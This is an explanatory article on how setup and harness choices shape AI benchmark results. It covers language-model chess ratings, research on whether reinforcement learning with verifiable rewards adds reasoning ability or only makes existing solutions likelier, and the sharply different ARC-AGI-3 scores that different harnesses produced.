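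One of these was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters and a rating of 1335. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on conversations about chess, then on selected reasoning from games in their own arena, which raised its rating to 1612. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the correct format, legal moves and moves among Stockfish's top three. The final model was rated 1776, higher than the much larger GPT-4.1, which was rated 1686 in the same mode.

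The total gain of 441 points is far too large to be chance. The last step, from 1612 to 1776, is less certain because the final model had played only 16 games and the two intervals overlap. Some of the improvement must come from following the protocol better, since the original model played worse than random moves. But Stockfish's judgments and the selected games also contained information about which moves are good, so this training probably taught the model new chess skill as well as helping it use the skill it already had.

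### Ratings of models from 2026

The most recent ratings come from *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public benchmark that includes models released up to November 2026. It gives each model the position as FEN and as a text diagram, along with the moves so far. A model that makes an illegal move gets one retry. The table shows some of its results, with the reasoning setting in brackets.

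| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (medium) | 2037 | 1923 to 2152 | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 |
| o3 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 27 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 |

The order of the top four is uncertain because their intervals overlap. Google's models also led Kaggle's chess leaderboard, where Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest ratings, according to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*.

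Three years after its release, the completion model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is still the highest-rated model in this harness that doesn't reason before it moves. The best reasoning models have overtaken it, but newer chat models rate far below it when they don't reason. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 rates 645 and Claude Opus 4.5 rates 175.

The reasoning setting can affect a model's chess rating more than the choice of model does. Gemini 3 Pro is rated 623 at medium effort and 1963 at high, and GPT-5.1 is rated 487 with reasoning off and 1430 at high. But more effort doesn't always help. GPT-5.5 is rated 523 at low effort and 501 at its highest setting, a difference well within the margin of error.

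Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) avoids ratings by testing whether a model can find the single best move in each of 100 new positions. When it appeared in December 2025, no leading model had solved as many as 40% of them. Five human players, most of them rated between 1700 and 2400, each tried 20 of the puzzles and solved between 40% and 75%. In October 2026 Epoch AI changed how the test handles a model that runs out of tokens, after outside auditors found that several Claude configurations often ran out before answering. The new harness prompts the model to continue, or to answer immediately if it has used its whole token budget. Epoch AI says scores stayed broadly similar but are not exactly comparable, and it no longer shows the old ones.

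### Why ratings from different benchmarks don't match

Three of these benchmarks rated both o3 and a player that moves at random, and two of them also rated Maia-1100.

| Player | *LLM CHESS* | *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* | *CHESSARENA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mover | −122 | 400 | 1524 |
| o3 | 758 | 1334 | 1948 |
| Maia-1100 | not rated | 1628 | 2220 |

o3 did not get 1,190 points better between the first column and the last. Since only rating differences carry meaning, each benchmark has to fix the scale somehow. *LLM CHESS* uses the estimated chess.com ratings of Dragon's levels, and the Lichess-based ranking uses engines with known ratings on that site. *CHESSARENA* starts every player at 1500 and ties none of them to an outside scale.

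Subtracting the random mover's rating doesn't solve the problem. o3 leads the random mover by 880 points in *LLM CHESS* and 934 in the Lichess-based ranking, but by only 424 in *CHESSARENA*. Forfeits may explain part of the difference. When a model forfeits to the random mover in *CHESSARENA*, the random mover's rating rises. The Lichess-based ranking fixes the random mover's rating at 400, so a forfeit can only lower the model's rating, and gpt-3.5-turbo has fallen to −500.

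The benchmarks also use different setups. *LLM CHESS* ran o3 at low effort and hid the earlier moves, while the other two supplied at least some of them. Even on a shared scale, o3 would therefore have several ratings. The notes to the *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, the continuing version of *LLM CHESS*, warn against comparing ratings from different pools of players.

Rating gaps between models also don't carry over reliably from one benchmark to another. A machine-written summary of the benchmark *ChessBench* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149 and GPT-5.5 at 1119, a gap of 30 points. In the Lichess-based ranking, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5.5 by at least 1,500 points at every pair of reasoning settings listed.

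## Mathematics and code: does reinforcement learning add ability or make it easier to sample?

Reinforcement learning probably taught Qwen3-8B some chess, but the arena games could not show how much of its gain was new skill. Researchers have studied this question more closely in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and a model can attempt the same problem hundreds of times. They mostly agree that the training makes a model much more likely to be right on its first attempt, but disagree about whether it also lets the model solve problems it could not solve before.

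### Training against a checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces RLHF's reward model with a program that checks answers. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so a well-written wrong answer gets nothing, even if a reward model might have scored it highly. However, the program usually checks only the result, so a correct answer reached through bad reasoning still gets the full reward.

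Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward r_i with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and answers with a negative A_i less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, each gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. If the model solves a problem only once in a thousand attempts, less than 1% of groups of eight will contain a right answer. RLVR therefore depends heavily on what the model can already do.

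### Leading with one sample and losing with a hundred

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model sometimes solves each of them. After training, the model solves the first easily but can almost never solve the second.

| Model | Chance of solving A in one try | Chance of solving B in one try | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 3% | 16.5% | 97.6% |
| Trained | 90% | 0.01% | 45.0% | 50.5% |

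With one sample, the trained model scores almost three times as high as the base model. But with a hundred samples, the base model will almost certainly solve A and has a 95% chance of solving B, while the trained model will probably never solve B. In this example, the base model starts to score higher at six samples.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that real models follow this pattern. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B, with versions trained by RLVR. They also tested programming models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models caught up and usually passed them within tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a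 set of technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at 128 samples.

The trained models also solved few problems that their base models could not. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On about 50 consecutive problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the model solved 23 before RLVR and 20 after, including only one it had not solved before.

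Yue and colleagues then followed Qwen2.5-7B through a longer training run. The table gives its scores on 821 competition-style problems from Omni-MATH that it had not trained on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The later training steps raised the score with one sample only slightly and lowered the score with 256 samples by more. But three of the other reinforcement learning algorithms the researchers tried scored between 69.2% and 69.7% with 256 samples, slightly above the base model. These results better support the claim that RLVR added little to the range of problems the model could solve than the claim that RLVR always narrows that range.

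They also argued that the base model could already write the trained model's solutions, because it gave them low perplexity. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. This evidence is weak because it came from only two problems and an average can hide a few very unlikely tokens. In a 1,000-token solution, lowering one token's probability from nearly 1 to one in a million raises the perplexity by only 1.4% but makes the base model about a million times less likely to write that solution.

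Training on another model's solutions, which does not depend on the model's own attempts succeeding, had a different effect. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on long solutions written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, and the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, beat the base model at every number of samples.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Scores based on many samples can overstate the ability of a model that guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

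Yue and colleagues knew of this risk and read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model produced sound solutions to five of the six they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. The programming results followed the same pattern, and guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes every test. Lucky guesses therefore can't explain the whole result, though the checks covered few of the hard mathematics problems.

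Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked reasoning on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K samples has both a correct answer and correct reasoning in its chain of thought (CoT), the written working. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with RLVR, and had another language model grade each solution several times.

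The base model caught up with the trained model when they counted only final answers, as Yue and colleagues had found. When they also graded the reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of samples up to 1,024. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the difference was less clear because the base model solved most problems within a few tries. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement.

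These results make the base model's late comeback on AIME less impressive. But the grader was a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it may have graded solutions more favorably when they were written in the long, explicit style that reinforcement learning encourages. Wen and colleagues checked some of its harder decisions by hand, but not enough to rule out this bias.

They also gave a mathematical reason why a reward for correct answers can improve reasoning. Let p be the share of a model's solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that such a solution reaches the right answer, and β the chance for a solution with faulty reasoning. With a large group, the average training signals are

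$$A_{\text{sound}}=\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad A_{\text{faulty}}=-\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as sound reasoning is more likely to succeed, training favors it. With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, sound solutions get about +1.46 on average and faulty ones −0.36. This explains how sound reasoning can become more common, but p must be above zero for the model to have any to reinforce. The argument therefore doesn't show that training produces reasoning the base model could never have sampled.

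### Longer training

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that their models had not trained for long enough. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and others, reported that prolonged reinforcement learning enlarged the set of problems a model could solve. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's group suspected that earlier experiments had used too narrow a range of tasks and stopped before real exploration began. They also acknowledged some loss in scores measured with many samples per problem.

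Later work suggests that training can enable a model to solve new problems while making it unable to solve others it could solve before. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked which problems a model could solve within 256 samples and found that the losses increasingly canceled the gains. A drop in the total can therefore hide gains on particular problems. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, the model's score with 256 samples rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks.

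*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation for the losses. If a model rarely solves a problem, training may strengthen a common wrong approach before the model has sampled the right one often enough. If so, the losses should occur mainly on problems the base model rarely solves, since it can't get worse at problems it never solves.

Small improvements to familiar steps can also make hard problems solvable in practice, according to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026). Suppose a problem takes 40 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model finishes correctly about once in 7,500 attempts, so 256 samples will probably all fail. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves the problem in about 13% of attempts. The base model could already take every step, so whether this is a new ability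 depends on whether we count steps or finished solutions.

### Running out of tokens

A model may also fail because it reaches its token limit before giving an answer. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the models they were trained from. These starting models had learned to write long reasoning before this round of reinforcement learning, unlike the models in most of Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests.

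For a token budget B, the score with one sample is

$$\text{pass@}1(B)=P(\text{finishes within }B)\times P(\text{right}\mid\text{finishes})$$

A model that finishes 60% of its answers and gets 80% of those right scores 48%. If training raises the share it finishes to 90%, the model scores 72%, even though it still gets 80% of its finished answers right.

Yang found that finishing more often explained most of the change where the starting model often ran out of tokens. This was the case for four training recipes at the limits used during their training. On physics problems, these four gained an average of 7.8 points from finishing more often and 0.2 from being right more often. The other 16 gained 0.2 points from finishing and 3.2 from being right. The starting models also recovered much of the difference when given a longer budget. On problems where the trained models had done better within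 about 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% at that limit and the starting models 44%. The starting models' score rose to 80% when they could write about 64,000 tokens.

Few gains came from problems that only the trained model could solve. Yang counted a problem as out of the starting model's reach if that model finished all eight of its answers and got every one wrong. After Yang subtracted the gains in the opposite direction, these problems contributed at most 2.1 points on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and confirmed only five. In most of the others, the starting model solved the problem with more samples, or the trained model's success did not repeat.

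The study included ProRL v2, a later version of the long-training approach. At its training limit, its whole gain on physics came from finishing answers more often. That result depends on the definition of "out of reach", which leaves out problems on which the starting model failed to finish even one of its eight answers. If Yang had counted unfinished answers as failures, ProRL v2 would have gained 6.7 points from problems its starting model never solved. Some of those problems may need only a larger budget, so the result neither confirms nor rules out the original ProRL claim.

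### Borrowing a few tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which changes in a model's writing produce the gain from reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Its score with one sample rose from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They then let the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens but raised the score to 18.4%, recovering about nine tenths of the gain. Each substitution affected everything the base model wrote afterwards, and its answers became nearly twice as long.

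Making the model favor its own most likely solutions, known as sharpening, did not reproduce the gain. The researchers tested this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each possible answer to a fixed power, here the fourth, and rescales the results. If a model has a 60% chance of writing one solution and a 40% chance of writing another, this changes the chances to about 84% and 16%, whichever one is right. The method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after reinforcement learning. On AIME it brought no consistent gain. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) likewise found that sharpening alone gave limited gains on models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and that a reward for correct answers gave larger ones.

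The table compares base and trained models from several studies, with one sample and with 256. One of these studies, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026), followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 training checkpoints.

| Study | Model and test | pass@1 before → after | pass@256 before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangera and Gupta | OLMo-2-1B, GSM8K | 58.0% → 61.3% | 94.5% → 96.9% |
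| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, AIME | 10.3% → 19.8% | 61.6% → 61.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, AIME | 19.8% → 28.3% | 68.3% → 66.8% |
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Omni-MATH | 10.2% → 28.3% | 69.1% → 63.9% |
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 34.5% → 76.3% | 96.2% → 95.4% |

The gains with one sample are much larger than the changes with 256 on every test except GSM8K, where the two are close. The small losses on AIME are less than two problems out of 120 and could easily be due to chance. GSM8K and MATH-500 leave little room to improve with 256 samples, so they can't show whether training would help much on harder problems.

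Zhang and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each AIME problem from a mixture of Qwen3-4B-Base and its trained version. The mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, clearly more than the trained model's 61.4%, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The training had therefore produced useful choices that the trained model's own score with many samples did not reflect. The mixture takes more compute than either model alone because it runs both at every token.

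As with Codex, a high score with many samples helps only a user who can recognize the right answer. Someone with one mathematics question and no answer key would do better with the trained model.

### Rewards that carry no information

If RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more likely, the reward might not need to be accurate. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table shows how much the model's MATH-500 score rose with each type of reward, as first reported.

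| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that match the model's own majority vote | 27.1 |
| Wrong final answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Answers in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right. Shao and colleagues attributed the gain partly to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one training step can change a token's probability. With a 20% limit, a token at 2% can't rise above 2.4%, but a token at 90% is unrestricted because its cap would be 108%. Training on random rewards may therefore strengthen the model's existing tendencies. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote code as part of its reasoning, without running it, and this usually helped. The frequency of this habit rose from 65% to over 90% with spurious rewards.

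The same rewards often failed on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, which lacked such a useful behavior. A gain on one Qwen model is therefore poor evidence that a new training method works in general.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposed that Qwen had already seen the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards gave steady gains. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traced the effect to particular layers, which it described as switching the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

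Memorized questions probably explain part of the MATH-500 result, but perhaps not all of it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reported gains in settings that its researchers believed were free of contamination, including with models outside the Qwen family. They found the clipping effect too small to provide a useful learning signal, although clipping did make the models' outputs less varied. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2 on the same answers with the same random rewards, and got different results. The choice of rewarded answers can't explain that difference, so something about the model's state before training must matter. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open, because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

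### Starting from a weak baseline

Training can also appear to improve reasoning if a poor prompt lowered the model's starting score. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues described a "spurious prompt" that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, without any training. This is close to the gain from training with random rewards. A study that measured the starting score with the default prompt could credit reinforcement learning with an improvement that a different prompt would have produced.

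Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind on AIME. Their trained model began nearly every answer with "Alright". When they forced only that first word on the base model, its score rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training. But forcing the model to write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate a pause to check its work, cut the score to 4.5%.

The starting scores in Yue and colleagues' tests may also be too low. They gave the base models no worked examples because the trained models got none, and acknowledged that base models often produced badly formatted or meaningless answers without examples. Qwen2.5-7B's rise from 34.5% to 76.3% on MATH-500 therefore probably came from learning to present answers as well as learning to find them. Leaving out the examples matters less with many samples, since some of the base model's answers will be in the right format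 anyway.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tried to separate these effects and found that short training mainly improved formatting, while longer training added a modest gain in reasoning. The researchers also tested the base model on 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 samples per problem, and a single sample was right 23.5% of the time.

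A fair comparison requires enough tokens for the base model to finish its answers, as well as better prompts. Yang recommends testing both models with at least the token limit used in training, since a shorter limit can make a more concise model look like a better reasoner. A short limit can also put the model trained with reinforcement learning at a disadvantage. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B learned to write longer answers, and with a limit of about 2,000 tokens it finished only 65% of them, compared with 98% for its base model.

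## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two harnesses, very different scores

A tight token limit can make a model look worse at mathematics than it is. A harness can also understate a model's ability in a game that lasts hundreds of turns, by deleting what the model has already worked out. This happened in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

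### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of abstract reasoning, introduced the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each of its 135 games shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes between moves. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player has to discover the rules by trying things. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine the rules learned earlier.

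The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept only games that at least two of them finished. This is what it means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from published game logs that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public games.

Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing companies' models, and another 55 fully private ones for its competition. Official scores come only from the semi-private games.

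It is unclear which of these sets is harder. The 2026 paper describes the public games as easier, but ARC Prize now says in its testing policy that they are harder than the semi-private ones. With ARC Prize's own harness, GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model before Astra, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper's description. Either way, a score on one set is a poor estimate of the score on the other.

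### Scoring by efficiency

The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of moves a model makes with the number people needed. If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the model takes a moves, the level earns

$$S=\min\!\Big(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\Big)^2$$

The baseline is the median number of moves among testers who finished the level. A model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for an hour or run a thousand simulations in code without lowering its score.

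Later levels count for more. Level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. If a game has n levels and the model finishes the first k, its score for the game is

$$E=\min\!\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first fraction is a cap, so a model can't make up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so a model that finishes three levels at the human pace earns 6/21, or about 29%. If it takes twice as many moves, it earns 7%. A model can therefore make a fair amount of progress and still score low. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

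To save money, ARC Prize stops a model that uses five times the human baseline on one level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level played that slowly would earn at most 4%. But a model stopped on level 2 also can't attempt the later levels, so the rule could matter more for a model that learns slowly at first and then plays well.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

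### What a model keeps between turns

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep. Each turn, the model receives the board as text and writes a reply, which can include notes to itself. The harness carries out the last action named in the reply and shows the model the whole reply again on the next turn. The harness provides no tools. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the software retries a structured reply it can't read, so formatting errors should do less harm than in *LLM CHESS*.

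OpenAI found that its models were also losing the private reasoning they write before each visible reply, because the harness discarded it after every action. The harness dropped the oldest messages too, once the history passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see at most 42 past boards. Good players need many more moves than that. For example, an agent system from the chipmaker NVIDIA finished the 25 public games in 6,624 moves, an average of 265 per game.

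The Provider Adapter harness uses the features that a model's developer built for long conversations. With OpenAI's models, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets long, a summary replaces the older part. OpenAI calls this compaction.

The public game cd82 can show the difference. The player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce the target pattern in the top left corner. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had discovered what one key did by turn 4 and what another did by turn 6. The table uses those two discoveries, but the model's thoughts are invented for illustration.

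| Turn | What happens | What the Standard harness keeps | What the Provider Adapter keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model considers several theories of the game, then replies with only an action. | The board and the reply, but none of the theories | The board, the reply and the theories |
| 4 | ACTION3 turns the container. The model suspects that its direction decides where the paint goes, but doesn't write this in its reply. | Boards that show the container turning | The boards and the idea about direction |
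| 6 | ACTION5 dips the container in paint. | Boards that show both effects, from which the model must work out the connection again | Both effects and the earlier idea, which together suggest a plan: match the target's direction, then dip |
| After about 42 | The history gets too long. | Only recent turns, plus any notes the model has copied into recent replies | Recent turns and a summary of the older ones |

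The real Opus 4.7 saw both effects by turn 6 but never combined them, and it scored 0% on the game. Dropped messages can't explain why it missed the connection at that point, since the history contained only six turns. ARC Prize saw this as a common weakness of the models themselves, which noticed what an action did but didn't turn it into a rule for winning. The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a game about sand or flooding, and it variously treated another game as Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

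One would also expect that drifting from a model that has to interpret the game afresh every turn. However, the evidence on GPT-5.5 came from a special run in which ARC Prize prompted it to describe its thinking more openly. Some of its theories may therefore have remained visible to it on later turns, in which case the harness explains less of the drifting.

A model that writes good notes can avoid part of the problem. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* quotes the shorthand Astra invented to track objects, coordinates and plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a series of changes to two mechanisms. The Standard harness therefore tests how well a model writes notes to itself as well as how well it learns a game.

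The original ARC-AGI-3 prompt told models that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation later reworded the prompt to invite notes more explicitly, but did not retest the six models it had already scored because this would have cost about $40,000. Later models may therefore have scored higher partly because of the new prompt.

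### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI became suspicious of the 7.8% score because GPT-5.6 Sol had done well at other games and at research mathematics. In July 2026 it reported results from running the benchmark through its own interface, retaining the hidden reasoning and using compaction instead of dropping messages. OpenAI uses these settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent.

On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. With its earlier reasoning available, the model spent less time thinking before each move and followed more consistent strategies. It finished all six levels of one game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

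Neither setting tells the model anything about the games' rules. The model had already worked out the missing information itself or seen it on the board. The improvement therefore reveals ability that the Standard harness had hidden, judging by the rough test of whether a change adds information about the right answer. OpenAI did not say how much of the gain came from each setting.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* mixes up the two sets of games, comparing Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. If the settings had also multiplied Sol's semi-private score by 2.9, it would have reached about 22%, which is still below Opus 5's. The public results can't establish whether the settings would have had the same effect on the semi-private games.

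### GPT-6 Astra on both harnesses

ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, from "none" to "max". This is a better comparison than OpenAI's because an outside organization ran it on games that the public hasn't seen. The table gives the score and cost of each run, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
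|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Changing the harness moved the score by 36 to 81 points, depending on the effort level. On the Provider Adapter, changing the effort moved it by about 3 points at most. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so small differences among the adapter scores may be due to chance, but the gap between the two harnesses is far too large to be explained that way.

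In the bottom row, effort is set to none, so the model should have little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet it still scored 61 points higher with the adapter. Most of the gain at this setting probably came from how the adapter handled the long history. Running Astra with only one of the two features switched on would confirm this or rule it out.

On the Standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. One possible reason is that a model without hidden reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, the model may have moved some of that thinking into hidden reasoning, which the harness does not keep.

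More effort usually made the runs cheaper, probably because a model that has figured out a game finishes it in fewer turns. All twelve runs still cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort level in 167 cases. In those cases, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens than the Standard harness, and ARC Prize measured its runs as about 3.66 times faster. If ARC Prize ran all 80 public and semi-private games at all six effort levels, the 167 cases are about a third of the 480 combinations of game and effort level. These cases are presumably easier than the rest, since the Standard harness solved them too, so the savings might differ on harder games.

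With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Frontier models generally played about as efficiently as people once they understood a game's rules. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even after they could finish the games.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote explains that Astra's run changed two settings, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. The 99.9% is also the best of six adapter runs, which averaged 98.3%.

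Other developers' models soon scored nearly as high. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. Some smaller models scored far lower, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%. Comparing these scores with Astra's requires knowing which harness was used for each.

### Claude Opus 5 and the public games

Claude Opus 5 has also received very different scores from different testers. In July 2026 it scored 30.16% on the semi-private games, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize had time to test it only at high reasoning effort, which is not its highest setting. Two companies then reported nearly perfect scores for the same model using their own harnesses.

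| Tester | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | 55 semi-private | 30.16% |
| NVIDIA | 25 public | 100.00% |
| Strands Agents | 25, apparently the public set | 99.95% |

NVIDIA used AVO, an agent system it had built to write faster code for its chips. AVO keeps a memory across conversations, and a supervisor redirects the main agent when it gets stuck. AVO finished all 183 levels, with the boards given as text. NVIDIA warns that the gap between its result and ARC Prize's 30% doesn't measure how much AVO contributed, because the reasoning setting and the evaluation also differed.

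Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a simpler system. The harness saves every board to a log file and lets the model search the log, write and run scripts, and submit a list of moves. When the list runs out, the model looks at the results and plans again. The model wrote 734 scripts over 25 games, about 29 per game. Strands Agents compares its score directly with ARC Prize's 30.16%, although its 25 games match the public set in number and ARC Prize's score comes from games outside that set.

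The difference in games doesn't account for the whole gap. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that when Opus 5 came out, the models in ARC Prize's tests had together completed only six of the 25 public games. Opus 5 had therefore completed at most six, while both companies report that it finished every level with their harnesses. The harnesses, perhaps along with a higher reasoning setting, clearly helped it a great deal on those games.

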